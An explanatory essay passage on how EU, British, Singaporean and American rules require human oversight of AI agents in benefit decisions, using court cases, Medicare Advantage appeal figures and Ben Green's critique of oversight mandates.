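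An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the deployer's duties are too weak because the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry them out. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since deployers must take steps to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 mentions "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Their other criticism is harder to answer. They argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time, which people often can't do with agents.

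Deployers must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so it may not cover logs the supplier stores. Six months can be too short. If a claimant challenges a January decision in August, the office may already have lawfully deleted the record of how its agents reached that decision.

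After a serious incident, the office must immediately tell the provider, which must report it to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days, reduced to 10 if someone has died and to two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under draft guidance described by the law firm Freshfields, the deployer must report the incident itself if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The time limit starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it might never start if an office doesn't check its agents' work.

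Most of this doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the high-risk rules.

| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are, or help to protect, regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on those dates | After a significant change to their design |
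| Systems for public authorities, even without such a change | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An office that deploys its agents before December 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change to the agents' design would bring that date forward, but it isn't clear whether replacing the underlying model would count. The duty to report incidents began formally on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it presumably has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

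### Decisions made without a person

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to requiring a person to be involved in each decision, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

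An office in Dublin that wanted to automate its decisions would probably need an authorising law. Without one, checking a random 25 of 500 claims wouldn't be enough, because the other 475 decisions would still be solely automated. Escalation would have the same problem for every claim that wasn't escalated, and a monitor would only add more automated processing. Sending all 60 refusals and stopped payments to a caseworker would cover the decisions most likely to do harm, but not everything Article 22 covers, since an approval that awards too little rent also has legal effects. If there is an authorising law, sampling and monitors are useful because they can be among the safeguards.

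The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects.

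An agent's finding could be the real decision in the same way, even if a caseworker signs the letter. This is hard to tell from the approval rate, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 96% of the findings, and the judgment sets no percentage. An office could make a better case that its caseworkers make the decisions by showing that they catch most planted errors, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this as proof.

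In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on token human involvement in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The Ola case was partly about penalties automatically deducted from drivers' earnings. In the Uber case, the company had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the decisions. The court wasn't persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Each Cigna denial reportedly received a signature after 1.2 seconds, which would be unlikely to count as human involvement under that reasoning.

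### Britain, Singapore and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. An organisation may now make most significant decisions without human involvement if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond to it, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use special category data. The benefits office could therefore automate many ordinary claims but would have to be more careful with one that depended on a claimant's disability.

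Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For involvement to be meaningful under the ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers must actively weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. A caseworker who skims the agents' summary would probably fail this test. A director who set a cap on refusals six months ago hasn't taken part in an individual decision, at least on the ordinary meaning of the words. The Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement further by regulation, so these conclusions could change.

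For claims that the office may automate, British law mostly requires it to respond when someone asks. At the 5% appeal rate that Cigna expected, three of the 60 claimants who get bad news each day would ask for a person. Handling those three would take a caseworker one hour a day, compared with 20 hours for all 60. Sampling and monitors can help the office find errors in the other 57 claims, but the three people who asked would still need a caseworker.

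Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends deciding in advance which points in a workflow need human approval, so escalation fits the framework well. It also recommends real-time monitoring and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The audits are an unusually sensible recommendation, because an office could follow most oversight rules without finding out whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

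In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing and government services. Agencies must test these systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, train the people who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight. Sampling and AI monitors could be part of the monitoring, and escalation could be part of the oversight. Agencies must work out for themselves what oversight is suitable, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements in particular cases.

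M-25-21 also calls for timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people harmed by an AI-enabled decision. Like the British Act, it relies partly on those people to start the review.

### Oversight that starts with the claimant

Sampling and escalation work only if the office picks the right claims to review. An appeal starts with the claimant, who may know something the agents don't, such as that £250 of her last payslip was back pay. Even if the office doubles the number of claims its agents decide, each claimant still has only one letter to read and a strong reason to check the decision.

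For an appeal to work, the letter has to give a reason she can understand and tell her how to object. She has to act in time, perhaps while looking for somewhere to live, and the person who hears the appeal must be able to change the result.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for people on Medicare, the American public health programme mainly for over-65s, and they often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million approval requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

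Appeals were very useful to the people who made them and overturned about 306,000 denials, but nobody appealed the other 2.8 million. Federal rules already require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a plan's denial on medical grounds, so these patients did have human review.

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those denied, so the figures don't show that the plans got four denials out of five wrong. People who appeal may have stronger cases, more persistent doctors or more to lose. Even if we count every successful appeal as a mistake by the plan, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on the denials that nobody appealed.

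| Suppose that, among the denials nobody appealed, | Then the share of all denials that were wrong is |
|---|---|
| none were wrong | 9.6% |
| the plans were wrong as often as in the appealed ones | 81.7% |
| all were wrong | 97.9% |

A successful appeal may not mean that the first decision was wrong. Doctors sometimes send a missing document with the appeal, and the plan may have been right to refuse without it.

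A random sample gives a much better estimate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 denials of advance approval by 15 large Medicare Advantage organisations, all from one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that the plans should have approved 13% of the requests under Medicare's coverage rules, far below 82%. If the same rate applied to the denials in 2023, about 416,000 would have been wrong, which is more than the number that people appealed.

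Appeal figures can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the benefits office rewrites its letters so that claimants can understand them, more people will appeal. If many of the new appeals are weak, the success rate will fall, and the director might wrongly conclude that the agents have improved.

The office should therefore use a random sample to estimate its error rate, and use each successful appeal to look for the causes of errors. The appeals team should tell whoever runs the agents why the first decision was wrong, or the office may keep making the same mistake, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

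### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that people must keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence doesn't support the policies' assumption that people can provide the oversight required, because people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong and may make its results worse when they intervene.

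Green's second, more troubling argument is that an oversight rule can help a flawed system get adopted. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or controversial algorithm can point to the person who checks it, and the policy makes this sound like an adequate answer. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier, who chose the system, can blame the caseworker.

Dinstein and Kim, who work at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, share part of this worry. They write for the IAPP that requiring human oversight can create "a false sense of security". They don't reject oversight, but they want organisations to decide first what the human reviewer is meant to do, because catching unfair decisions takes different knowledge from catching calculation errors.

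Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. To test its oversight, the benefits office might plant 100 errors in a normal day's work for its caseworkers. If they caught 70, the true share of errors they catch would probably be between 60% and 78%, and the office would have to explain in public why that was good enough.

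Existing law meets only part of Green's proposal. Under the AI Act, public bodies must assess how many high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before using them, and must describe how they will carry out human oversight. But a description isn't evidence that the oversight works. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a one-off or periodic assessment suits agents badly because their behaviour may change. The American memorandum comes closer to Green's proposal because it requires testing in advance, but it doesn't give the public a veto.

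The main drawback of the proposal is delay. If the agents get 4% of claims wrong and the caseworkers they would replace get 10% wrong, waiting a month would mean about 600 more wrong decisions in 10,000 claims. This objection is fair, but an office can't know its agents are better until it tests them. A more serious problem is that a test before adoption may not predict how well people will check the agents' work two years later, after seeing thousands of correct findings, so the office would need to repeat the test.

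### What a mandate still secures

Defenders of mandatory review can accept most of Green's evidence and still want the rule. Uber's drivers could challenge the company's account of its reviewers because Article 22 made human involvement legally relevant. Without such a rule, Uber could have admitted that software closed their accounts, and the drivers would have needed another ground for complaint. A mandate lets a court test whether people were meaningfully involved, and makes it harder for an organisation to claim that nobody made the decision.

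The other defence is that a claimant may be owed consideration by a person, even one who is no more accurate than the agents. Green's evidence about errors doesn't refute this, because it concerns a different purpose of human review. But a caseworker who signs without reading provides neither consideration nor real accountability, so this defence supports a law like Article 22 only where someone enforces the law against token review.

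Green's demand for evidence can apply to this purpose too, but the office would have to measure whether caseworkers consider people's circumstances. Planted errors would show only whether they catch mistakes, and a caseworker might catch 95 of 100 without ever opening a claimant's letter. The office could check whether caseworkers read what claimants write, whether they can explain their decisions without repeating the agents' reasons, and how often they use their power to make an exception.
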